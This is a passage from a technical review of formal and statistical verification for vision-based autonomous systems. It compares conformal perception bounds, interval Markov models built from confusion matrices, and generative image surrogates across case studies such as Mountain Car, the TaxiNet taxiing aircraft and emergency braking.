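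The optimiser must use different runs from those that set C. Otherwise, the weights would suit the calibration runs better than a new run, and the scores would no longer be exchangeable. Using more runs for the weights gives slightly tighter bounds but leaves fewer for calibration, which makes coverage vary more.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on forecasts rather than camera estimates, with a coverage target of 95 per cent. For the paths of simulated pedestrians, predicted 20 steps ahead, average coverage of whole trajectories was 95.6 per cent, compared with 99.4 per cent for the union bound. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter, coverage was 95.3 and 99.3 per cent respectively. The union bound's extra coverage came from wider error bounds, which would produce larger reachable sets in a reachability tool.

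### Separate bounds for regions of the state space

Perception errors often depend more on where a vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. Two runs may reach a difficult corner at different times, in which case a time-based bound has to be wide at all of those times. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, instead divide the state space into M regions and compute a bound for each:

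1. They set aside some of the runs and use them to choose the boundaries of the regions.
2. For each remaining run and each region, they record the largest error that the network made while the vehicle was in that region. If the vehicle leaves and comes back, all of its visits count towards the same score.
3. They compute a conformal bound for each region with a failure probability of α/M.
4. They apply the union bound over the regions. With probability at least 1 − α, the error stays within the local bound throughout the run.

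With α = 0.05, each of the seven regions gets a failure probability of 0.05/7, so a finite bound for a region needs at least 139 runs that enter it. Bounding 90 steps separately would need 1,799 runs. A run that never enters a region has no score there, but it also cannot violate that region's bound, so leaving it out does not weaken the guarantee.

A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries. It starts with random divisions of the state space, keeps the better half, and produces new candidates by combining and randomly changing the ones it kept. The best version favours tight bounds in regions the vehicle visits often. It also gives more weight to early steps, because an error near the start of the analysis has longer to grow.

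In the later paper, Geng and colleagues let the regions have unequal failure probabilities, as long as the probabilities still add up to α. They choose these probabilities and the boundaries together, using the runs set aside for that purpose.

### From the error bound to a reachable set

The tool Verisig computes the reachable sets without using probabilities, under the assumption that the error always stays within the bound for the vehicle's current region.

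The sets contain the whole of a real run with probability at least 1 − α. They include every state that the vehicle can reach with errors inside the bounds, so a run can leave them only if at least one error exceeds its bound, which happens with probability at most α. The errors can depend on one another in any way, because the proof uses only the probability that a violation occurs anywhere in a run.

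The theorem in Geng and colleagues' paper treats the bound as fixed, but the 1 − α guarantee of ordinary conformal calibration also averages over calibration sets. Engineers can either count the calibration set among the random draws in the final claim or choose a higher rank, as described above. Otherwise, the sets computed from a particular calibration may be slightly less reliable than stated.

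Regions also make the computation slower. If the set of possible states overlaps two regions, the tool has to follow each part as a separate branch with its own error bound, and these branches may split again at later steps. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by grouping those whose centres lie close together and replacing each group with one larger set. This remains sound, but the larger set includes extra states.

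### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must first reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. In this version, a network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 pixel greyscale image. The controller, also a network, receives that estimate and the car's true speed, so perception error affects only the position.

Waite and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs. They kept 2,000 for testing and used 500 to choose the regions and 1,500 to calibrate the bounds. With 1,500 runs, separate calibration of all 90 steps would have given infinite bounds. Their experiments do allow a comparison of the other approaches, with position measured on a scale from −1.2 to 0.6:

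| Error bound | Widest reachable set | Average computing time (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 |
| Bounds weighted by time | 0.225 | 1,044 |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 |

The single bound uses the unweighted largest-error score, and it leaves the car's position uncertain over more than half of the scale. Adding regions does not always help. The widest set was 0.520 with five equal regions but 0.230 with four, presumably because the boundaries of the five regions fell in less useful places.

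Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment and added up the widths of the reachable sets over the 90 steps. With seven regions, the total was 4.360, about 21 per cent less than the 5.508 for the best time-weighted bounds, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two or three regions, the total was larger than the best time-weighted result. Allowing unequal failure probabilities made almost no difference with seven regions.

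In the test runs, coverage was 95.2 per cent for the seven regions and 94.2 per cent for the best time-weighted bounds. Coverage varies between calibration sets, and testing on 2,000 runs adds some random variation, so the shortfall in the second figure is not evidence of a mistake.

The range of starting positions is a more serious problem. The runs started anywhere from −0.55 to −0.45, but the reported set sizes come from 200 starting intervals of width 0.0001, which Waite and colleagues place between −0.51 and −0.49, the middle fifth of that range. The 5 per cent failure allowance applies to runs from the whole range, so if all the violations came from the middle fifth, 25 per cent of the runs starting there could exceed their bounds. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the theorem does not exclude it. Waite and colleagues also plotted reachable sets for the whole range, to which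 the 95 per cent figure does apply, and there too the region-based sets were narrower than the time-weighted ones at every step.

The images were also blurred by overlaying each one with fainter copies shifted to the left and right. The network had trained on images with altered contrast but no blur, while the calibration and test images all had the same blur. Geng and colleagues present the experiment as a test under distribution shift. It shows that conformal bounds can accommodate a network working on images unlike those it trained on if the calibration set contains such images, but it does not test a shift after calibration.

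### A racing car with LiDAR

The second case study in Geng and colleagues' paper is a one-tenth-scale racing car that has to turn a corner in a hallway. The car uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, instead of a camera, but the method is the same. A network uses each scan of 21 distances to estimate how far the car is from its planned path and how far its heading is off. A particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once, then smooths the estimates. Most of the large errors occur near the corner.

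The team recorded 4,000 runs of 50 steps, using 1,000 to choose the regions, 1,000 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 to test them. This time they divided the floor plan in two dimensions.

| | Nine regions | Time-weighted bounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total area of reachable sets (m²) | 2.456 | 2.469 |
| Proven distance from the walls (cm) | 20.95 | 19.82 |
| Coverage in test runs | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time (hours) | 212.5 | 195.5 |

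Each column gives the version with the smallest total area. The two methods differ in area by only about 0.5%. Raising the limit on the number of branches from 300 to 500 reduced the area for the nine regions by a further 0.010 square metres, almost as much as the 0.013 difference between the two methods. The advantage in distance from the walls is clearer, though still only about a centimetre.

Regions probably help less here because the controller always turns the wheels fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. Whenever the range of possible estimates includes zero, the tool has to follow both steering choices. Geng and colleagues report that this caused most of the branching and that the boundaries between regions caused little of it.

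Merging branches too aggressively weakened the guarantee. With a limit of 25 branches, the computation took only 49 hours, but the total area rose to 3.885 square metres and the proven distance from the walls fell to 9 centimetres. Raising the limit above 100 did not increase the proven distance further, because the car passes closest to the wall before the number of branches becomes large.

### Why the data must come from the same controller

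The errors in a run depend on where the controller takes the vehicle, so calibration runs must be on-policy, meaning recorded while the controller being verified was driving. Waite and colleagues state this as an assumption and leave data from other controllers to future work.

In the one-variable loop, an error bound calibrated with one controller can fail with another. Suppose the perception error is at most 0.2 when |x| ≤ 1 but can reach 0.8 further out. A controller that starts from |x| ≤ 1 and subtracts half the estimate never leaves the inner range, because the next |x| is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Its calibration runs will therefore give a bound of no more than 0.2. A controller that subtracts 1.9 times the estimate would also bring x to zero if perception were perfect, but with an error of 0.2 it can overshoot from 1 to −1.28, where the error can reach 0.8.

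Bounds for separate regions have the same problem, even though they refer to places instead of times. A region's score is the largest error across all of a run's visits to it. A controller that stays in the region longer gives the network more chances to make a large error, and one that takes a different path through it produces different images.

When engineers verify a finished controller, they can satisfy the requirement by recording enough runs with that controller. If the proof fails and they change the steering law, they need new runs. Dean and colleagues had already warned that data collected with one controller do not represent the observations a new one will receive.

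The difficulty becomes circular when the bound affects how the vehicle drives. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a car planning its path around a pedestrian. A new bound on the pedestrian's movements changes the car's plan, the pedestrian reacts to the new plan, and the bound no longer applies. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes the same limitation for controllers that adjust themselves between batches of runs. Both papers add a margin to the bound each time the controller changes. This requires a known limit on how much the change can increase the score.

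*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) avoids the dependence on the controller by using a stricter score. A four-legged robot walks through rooms full of chairs, and its perception system draws a box around each obstacle. The score for a room is the smallest amount by which the boxes must be enlarged to enclose every obstacle from every sampled viewpoint. Because the score allows for the worst of these viewpoints, it does not depend on which ones the robot's route includes. The rooms must still come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, and the planner must use the sampled viewpoints.

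In 100 new simulated rooms, the share in which the robot mistook part of an obstacle for free space stayed below the allowed limit at every level tested. A simpler conformal method, which limited the error rate averaged over viewpoints, exceeded its limit at every level. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to the change in the states that the robot visits, but the way the test counted failures is a second cause. A room counted as a failure if the robot made a mistake at any point along its route, whereas the simpler method controlled only an average over single views, so it could have exceeded its limit even if the robot had visited exactly the states in the calibration data.

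## Error rates as a probabilistic model

Perception contracts and error bounds limit the size of an error, so the analysis has to assume that the worst allowed error could occur at every step. This assumption is too conservative if large errors are rare. A table of error rates gives the probability of each possible estimate for each true state. A program called a model checker can then use this table to compute the probability that the control loop fails.

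Most developers already have the data for such a table, because they evaluate classifiers with a confusion matrix, which counts how often the classifier outputs each class for each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives a procedure for turning a confusion matrix into a model of the whole system.

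### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this idea to Boeing's TaxiNet, using 11,108 test images with known positions and headings. They sorted the positions into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into three groups. An aircraft counts as straight if it points within about 11.7 degrees of the runway's direction. The counts for heading were:

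| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages in each row replace the camera and the network, and simple rules describe the rest of the loop. The controller steers the aircraft straight, left or right, and each action either leaves the aircraft in its current band and heading group or moves it to a neighbouring one. Together, these rules and percentages form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

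When an aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead, the controller should keep it going straight. The network correctly places the aircraft in the centre band 84.2 per cent of the time, but 30.4 per cent of the time it estimates that the aircraft is pointing left. When both happen, the controller turns right. Over all combinations of estimates, the probability is 0.61 that the aircraft goes straight, 0.27 that it turns right and 0.12 that it turns left.

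A run fails if the aircraft goes more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees from the runway's direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues graph the failure probabilities, which can be calculated from their published transition probabilities. An aircraft that starts centred and straight has a 0.9 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within three control steps and a 1.7 per cent chance of turning too far. Within 29 steps, these chances rise to about a fifth and a quarter.

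The numbers are this high partly because the model is crude. A single wrong turn can move the aircraft sideways by a whole band. To keep the chain simple, the team also assumed that errors in position and heading are independent.

The team also added a run-time guard, a set of rules that reject an image if the network's internal activity resembles its activity on images it had misjudged. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, and the network was more accurate on the rest. With the guard, the published chain gives failure probabilities of about 0.4 and 0.8 per cent over three steps, less than half the earlier figures.

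The same kind of table can describe a perception system that returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate, as in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). The table can become very large. For example, the 15 combinations of position and heading in the taxiing model would allow 32,768 sets.

### Frequencies that look exact

The Markov chain treats each measured frequency as the true probability, which is most misleading for rare errors. The test data contain 398 images from the leftmost band, and the network placed none of them to the right of centre. The chain therefore gives this mistake a probability of zero. As with the 400 failure-free simulations described earlier, the data show only that the true probability is probably below about 0.75 per cent. An aircraft at the left edge that made this mistake would steer further left and leave the taxiway.

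Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probabilities. They had to remove every transition that never occurred in the data for FACT to reach three control steps, and it could not get further within two hours. They tested the effect of this removal in one case, the probability of turning too far within two steps. Keeping the transitions barely changed the interval but raised the computing time from 6 to 141 seconds. This comparison does not cover the example above, because an aircraft starting at the centre cannot reach the far-left band and then make a mistake there within two steps.

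### Intervals in place of single numbers

Another approach is to put a confidence interval around each entry in the table before analysing the loop. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true probability at least as often as its stated level, however small the sample.

If a detector misses an obstacle in 1 of 10 independent frames, the measured miss rate is 10 per cent. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval is the miss rate p at which one miss or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent:

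(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025

The upper end of the interval is p = 0.445. The lower end is the miss rate at which the probability of one or more misses in ten frames is 2.5 per cent. Solving 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 0.0025. One miss in ten frames is therefore compatible with any miss rate from 0.25 to 44.5 per cent.

Replacing the probabilities in the chain with intervals gives an interval Markov decision process. This model also includes nondeterministic choices, which have no probabilities attached. The model needs them because each bin covers a range of real positions, and the same action may lead to different bins depending on where in that range the vehicle is. The model checker finds the lowest probability of safety over all these choices and all probabilities the intervals allow.

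For example, a state might have three possible successors, from which the loop stays safe with probability 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50. If the measured frequencies of these successors are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, the estimated probability of safety is 0.9475. If the intervals are 0.6 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0 to 0.1, the model checker first gives each successor its minimum probability, which uses 0.7 of the total. It then assigns the remaining 0.3 to the most dangerous successors first, which raises the third to its maximum of 0.1 and the second to its maximum of 0.3. The worst case is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.914. The model checker repeats this calculation from the end of the run back to the start.

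### Emergency braking

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed a car that brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle. The car brakes only in frames where its detector finds the obstacle. The team divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate for each bin.

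The team then used the union bound, dividing the total error allowance α equally among the bins. With 20 bins and α = 0.05, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.0025. For 1 miss in 10 frames, the interval would run from about 0.01 per cent to 61 per cent.

The detection rate also changes within a bin, but the interval covers only the average rate. In a synthetic test, Cleaveland and colleagues set the true detection rate to 50 per cent at 35 metres, falling to 38 per cent at 40 metres. The interval for a bin spanning this range needs an extra margin of about 12 percentage points on each side. In practice, nobody knows the true curve, so the team fitted a smooth curve to the data using logistic regression and used its change across the bin as the margin.

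They proved that, with confidence 1 − α, the resulting model gives a valid range for the probability of safety if the true detection rate varies within each bin no more than the margin allows. They report that this condition largely held in their experiments. A sudden drop in detection at one distance could still violate it, because a smooth curve might miss the drop.

Wider bins contain more frames, so their confidence intervals are narrower, and they take less time to check, but they need larger margins.

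In CARLA, the team recorded 181,000 frames from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting each run at a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true collision probability was likely between 62 and 70 per cent.

The method's predicted range contained the measured result at every bin width tested. Without the extra margin, it did so only for narrow bins. The model based on point estimates never produced a range that contained the true value. This is good evidence for using both the intervals and the margin, at least for this car and obstacle. The frames were not on-policy, however, because the car recorded them at constant speed without braking. The model assumes that the detection rate depends only on distance.

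### A verified 0.69 for a system that always succeeded

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build a similar model for perception systems that estimate position. They divide the state space into tiles, count the estimates made in each tile, and put a Clopper-Pearson interval around each frequency. They also test whether the model still fits in a new environment.

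Their first theorem assumes that, with confidence 1 − α over training datasets, the model contains the true behaviour of the system. It also assumes that every behaviour in the model is safe with probability at least 1 − β. It follows that, with confidence 1 − α, the real system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. The proof is short because the worst case over a set of behaviours cannot be better than any one member of the set.

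In the first experiment, a simulated agent tries to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. Instead of a camera, it uses estimates of the waypoint's position with random noise added, and 200 estimates are recorded in each of 576 tiles. For α = 0.05, the verified probability of success ranges from 0.69 for the furthest starting point to 0.84 for the nearest. In simulation, the agent succeeded in every run, and the 99 per cent confidence interval for its success rate has a lower bound of 0.9947.

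Much of this gap comes from the tiles. The model included every transition the real system made, but only about a fifth of the model's transitions occurred in the real system. The model checker can use the other four-fifths to construct failures. Smaller tiles reduce the problem. In a separate comparison, the verified probability rose from 0.036 with 1-unit tiles to 0.695 with 0.75-unit tiles and 0.9998 with 0.5-unit tiles. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the range of 0.69 to 0.84, which also comes from 0.5-unit tiles and α = 0.05.

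The second experiment also uses Mountain Car, but with random noise added to the images. Peper and colleagues report a verified success probability of 0.9991 from two starting states. In both, the car is already near the goal and moving fast towards it. Under the task's standard equations of motion, it reaches the goal within four steps even if it pushes the wrong way every time. These results are therefore almost no evidence of the perception system's quality.

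The algorithm for building the model also has gaps, which matter because the theorem assumes that the model contains the real system. One is that the algorithm divides α among the possible estimates but not among the tiles. Mountain Car has 1,008 tiles and 11 bins for the estimation error. The intervals in any one tile are all correct with probability at least 95 per cent, but across the whole model as many as 50 tiles could be expected to contain a wrong interval. Dividing α among the tiles as well, as Cleaveland and colleagues do with their bins, would fix this but make the intervals roughly 60 per cent wider.

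The algorithm assigns no interval to estimates that never occur in a tile's data, which in effect gives them a probability of zero. Mountain Car has 100 images per tile. At the confidence level the algorithm uses for each interval, an estimate that appears in none of them could still have a probability of up to 5.9 per cent.

Including these estimates would mean using intervals that start at zero and end above it, which some methods cannot handle. Cleaveland and colleagues require every interval to be either exactly zero or entirely above zero, because the possible transitions must be known in advance for their model checker to work. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a more cautious way of building models from data, which can include transitions absent from the data and so produces intervals that start at zero.

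The algorithm also checks the equations of motion only at the corners of each cell, using the lowest and highest values of the state and the estimate. This is sound if the change in state always rises or always falls as each value increases, but not in general. The Mountain Car controller is a neural network that chooses between pushing left, pushing right and doing nothing. If it pushes left at both ends of a range of estimates but right in the middle, the corner check misses the push to the right. A sound analysis would have to bound the controller's output over the whole range, as the neural network verifiers described earlier do.

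(As printed, the algorithm also calculates the change in state with the wrong sign. This is presumably a misprint, since the models contained every recorded trajectory.)

The theorem still holds for any model that meets its premises, but the published algorithm does not guarantee the model's stated 95 per cent confidence. The model covers every recorded trajectory, which supports its account of which transitions are possible but does not show that their probabilities lie inside the intervals.

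### Errors that persist from frame to frame

All these models assume that the errors in successive frames are independent once the state is known. Each time the loop returns to a state, the model draws a new estimate from the same row of the table, as if the weather and lighting had been chosen again at random.

Suppose a camera misses an obstacle in 10 per cent of frames, and the car must detect it at least once in ten frames to stop in time. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the camera either sees the obstacle in every frame or misses it in every frame, the probability is one in ten. If each miss has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁹, or about 1.3 per cent.

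All three cameras have the same confusion matrix. More data would narrow the interval around the 10 per cent miss rate but would not show which camera the car has.

Whether errors persist depends on their cause. According to *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, interference from rain can cause independent errors in successive frames, while a reflective car keeps causing the same error. Overestimates of distance are likely to be positively correlated between neighbouring frames, according to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), which treats independence as the most optimistic case.

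Systems often fail because of long runs of missed detections. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker keeps tracking a stopped car through short gaps in detection but loses it after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, as long as the gaps between detections were short.

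The run-time guard on the taxiing aircraft depends on the same assumption. The system aborts if the guard rejects ten images in a row. With a rejection rate of 17.9 per cent and independent images, the chance of this at any one step is about 3 in 100 million. If poor light made the guard reject every image, the system would always abort in that light.

Correlation between frames can also make the calculated confidence intervals too narrow. The 181,000 frames in the braking study came from only 500 approaches. With 5-metre bins, each approach contributes roughly nine frames to a bin. If those nine frames always gave the same result, the bin would contain only 500 independent observations instead of about 4,300, and the correct interval would be about three times as wide as the calculated one. The actual correlation is probably weaker than this, but the Clopper-Pearson formula does not account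 for it.

One remedy is to include the previous error in the model's state, so that the model predicts each error from the one before. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews sensor models that do this. The data must then consist of sequences rather than separate images, and the table needs more rows. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) sets aside part of the allowed risk for situations where detection is unreliable, and uses a more cautious detection rate in the remaining situations to allow for correlation over time.

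### A separate table for each condition

If lighting is the main reason that errors persist, engineers can build a separate model for each kind of light. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) did this for TaxiNet in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They divided the Boeing images into bright and dark sets and made a confusion matrix for each. The network's heading estimates were 91.25 per cent accurate in bright images and 53.87 per cent in dark ones. The new matrices also record errors in position and heading together, so the model no longer treats them as independent.

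The team then calculated the probability of failure over 40 steps, divided into two periods of 20. They required the aircraft to start centred and straight with probability at least 90 per cent and took the worst case for the remaining 10 per cent. For comparison, they included a pooled model, in which the light is randomly bright or dark at each step.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---:|
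| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is about ten times the figure for a bright day and little more than half the figure for darkness. Someone using the pooled model could not tell that the aircraft was fairly reliable in good light, or that restricting it to good light would prevent most of the failures.

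The pooled figure is less misleading as an average over many runs. The overall accuracy reported by Păsăreanu and colleagues implies that about 43 per cent of the images were bright. If 43 per cent of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average failure probability would be about 0.33, close to the pooled 0.307. Persistent lighting matters much less here than in the obstacle example, where failure requires ten misses in a row. The taxiing aircraft can fail after only a few bad estimates, which are common in the dark even if each one is independent.

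Watson and colleagues also bound the risk of failure when the order of lighting conditions is unknown. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely starting states that still holds at the end of every successful period, whatever the lighting. If the probability of failure in one period is at most ε whenever this condition holds at the start, the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light alone, they found such a condition with ε = 0.01, which gave a limit of 9.6 per cent over ten periods. For any mixture of bright and dark, ε was 0.306 and the limit over ten periods was 97 per cent.

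A second case study involves a small racing car that uses LiDAR. The calculated failure probability was 0.338 for four left turns, 0.069 for four right turns and zero for four straight sections. The zero comes from measured frequencies without confidence intervals, so it has the same weakness as the zeros in the first taxiing model. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the high failure probabilities because both models are simplified.

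Separate tables remove only the correlation caused by conditions the engineers have identified. Within the dark set, the model still draws each error independently, even if a particular shadow or worn marking causes the same error for several seconds. Engineers could add more conditions, but each one splits the images into smaller groups and widens the intervals. Watson and colleagues leave continuous changes, such as light fading at dusk, to future work.

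## Generative models in place of the camera

Perception contracts, error bounds and tables of error rates replace both the camera and the perception network, so the analysis deals only with estimates. A perception surrogate replaces only the camera, using a generative model to produce an image from the vehicle's state. The real perception network then processes this image. The verifier can therefore find mistakes in the network that no test image triggered, but the proof covers only images that the surrogate can generate.

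A camera can record many different images while the system is in the same state, so most surrogates have a few extra inputs, called latent variables, that account for the differences. Given the state x and latent variables z, the generator G produces the image G(x, z), and the estimate is N(G(x, z)).

### Joining the generator to the network

Katz and colleagues introduced this approach using the taxiing aircraft. Their generator produces images of 8 × 16 pixels, the perception network's input format, so the two can be joined into one network. Its inputs are the position p, the heading error θ and two latent variables. All four have known limits, so tools designed for controllers that receive the state directly can analyse the joined network.

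The team trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. A GAN consists of two networks with opposing goals. One generates images, and the other learns to tell them from the training images. The team intended the latent variables to capture changes along the runway, such as whether a centreline dash or a gap is in view.

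The resulting generator was realistic, but it had 2.76 million parameters and a convolutional structure that most verifiers could not handle. The team therefore used distillation, training a simpler network with four hidden layers of 256 units to reproduce the large generator's images. This reduced the size to about 232,000 parameters. They also tried training the small network directly against the network that detects fakes, but it learned to produce only images of the gaps between dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered images that contain a dash.

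The team then ran the analysis over 16,384 cells described earlier on the joined network, letting the latent variables take any allowed value.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway from almost any starting position on it, if its heading error is reasonably small. The exceptions are cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of straight ahead, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and then stops changing, so the aircraft stays in that region as long as every image is one that the generator can produce.

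The first verification results led Katz and colleagues to change the surrogate. During training, each latent variable ranged from −1 to 1, but values near the ends often produced images with artefacts. The team cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the square of possible latent values. This is reasonable if a camera could never produce the removed images. Because removing images can only make a proof easier, the team had to check that it had not removed realistic ones. It used a measure called recall and found no significant loss.

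The proof also assumes that the controller updates the steering once a second. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used the same generator to study steering that changes continuously. In each cell, they approximated the joined network by a linear function plus an error margin, which a network verifier can check. They then computed the aircraft's motion with a standard reachability tool. The margin covers the difference between the linear function and the joined network, but whether the generator resembles the camera remains an open question.

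### Measuring what the generator leaves out

An unrealistic generated image can make a safe system harder to verify, but it cannot make an unsafe system pass verification. A real image that the generator cannot produce is a more serious problem, because the controller might respond to it in a way that the proof does not cover. Recall measures how well the generator covers real images.

For each training image, Katz and colleagues gave the generator the state in which the image was taken and searched for the latent values that produced the closest match. They measured the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel is white in one image and black in the other, or that all 128 pixels differ by about 0.088 each. Recall at a distance r is the share of training images that have a generated image within r.

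The measure distinguished well between the two small generators. The distilled generator's worst match had a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line, at a state near the limit of the training range. The other generator's worst match was missing large parts of a centreline dash.

The proof does not use recall, however. The verifier computes the range of steering angles only for the generated images. If a real image lies 0.3 from the nearest generated one, its steering angle may fall outside that range.

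Distances of this size can matter. Julian and colleagues drove the aircraft off the taxiway by changing no pixel by more than 0.028, so each changed image was at most 0.32 from the original. Akinwande and colleagues later measured a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.0407 for the distilled generator with both latent variables set to zero, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.46 per image. Using the best latent values for each image would give a closer match. Most differences of this size are probably harmless, but the distance alone is not enough to establish that a particular difference is.

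Two additions would bring recall into the safety argument. First, the verifier would have to consider every image within distance r of each generated image, so that the steering range also covered any real images there. Second, engineers would have to use held-out images to estimate how often real images lie within r of a generated one. Katz and colleagues used the training images, on which a generator could achieve perfect recall by memorising them.

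With 1,000 held-out images, for example, the engineers could set r to the largest distance measured for any of them. A new image drawn in the same way would then lie outside the verified balls with probability at most 1 in 1,001. To make a claim about whole taxi runs, they would need the largest distance in each run, as with the error bounds described earlier.

A ball of radius 0.32 would also include contrived patterns like those of Julian and colleagues, so the proof might fail because of images that no camera would record. The verifier would have to handle changes to 128 pixels in addition to the four original inputs. Katz and colleagues leave combining latent variables with pixel noise to future work.

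### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues tightened the taxiing analysis and introduced a harder problem, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state is the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. A surrogate generates a 32 × 32 pixel image, one network uses the image to estimate the distance, and a second uses that estimate and the true speed to choose a braking command 20 times a second.

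The braking command u ranges from 0 to 1, and the car slows at 2.53 + 5.40u metres per second squared. The starting distances range from 0 to 60 metres and the speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second. The team divided these ranges into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. The analysis covers 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, by which time even a car that never receives a braking command has stopped.

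Cai and colleagues compose the equations of motion with the generator and the controller, which preserves the link between state and control action that the taxiing analysis lost. They also unroll several steps into one larger network, so the verifier doesn't have to replace the reachable set with a looser approximation after each step.

Their method proved 2,669 cells safe and found unsafe runs in 3,463, but left the other 3,868 unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of these with the same greyscale generator, finding 3,867 safe and one unsafe. Nearly all the earlier uncertainty therefore came from loose bounds.

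Their procedure tries cheap methods first and uses expensive ones only where necessary:

1. It simulates 5,000 random starting states and latent values per cell. If any run hits the obstacle, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
2. For the remaining cells, it bounds the reachable set one step at a time.
3. If the bounds are too loose, it tightens them and splits the cell into smaller pieces.
4. It then analyses several steps together, as Cai and colleagues did.
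5. Finally, it works backwards from the collision to find which states could lead to one. If the forward reachable set at some intermediate step contains none of those states, the cell is safe.

The last method verified 3,774 cells, more than any other. Analysing several steps together added only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it added so few.

| Surrogate and method | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Unresolved cells | GPU-hours |
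|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greyscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The cells that the earlier method had left unresolved took about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours, an average of 16 minutes per cell. Those it had already proved safe took less than 14 seconds each.

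In most of the unsafe cells, even full braking could not prevent a collision. By the equations above, a car that brakes fully from the first step still hits the obstacle from about 32 per cent of the starting states. The controller and the surrogate together raise the unsafe share to only about 35 per cent of the cells.

The greyscale proof covers very little variation in the images. It limits each of the generator's four latent variables to ±0.01. Katz and colleagues trained their generator over ±1, and if the braking generator had a similar training range, the proof covers about 1 per cent of each variable's range. The camera model in the proof would then produce nearly the same image every time the car was at a given distance.

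### Latent variables with a physical meaning

A GAN's latent variables have no direct physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell which weather or lighting is covered by a proof for values between −0.01 and 0.01. For the colour version of the problem, Akinwande and colleagues built a surrogate whose only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. They call it a stochastic world model. A world model is a network trained to generate what a camera or other sensor would record in an environment.

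The distance to the obstacle determines the geometry of the image. The sun's altitude changes the image's appearance by rescaling and shifting whole feature maps, the grids of numbers that the network turns into an image. A feature map h becomes (1 + γ(z))h + β(z), where γ and β are each a linear function of the latent variable z plus a constant. Standard verifiers can bound this calculation.

The data came from 240 simulated approaches in which the real controller received the true distance. Each approach had a fixed sun altitude. The team used 150 approaches for training, 40 for validation and 50 for testing, so no test image came from an approach used in training. The finished model has 28,591 parameters and trained in about 30 seconds.

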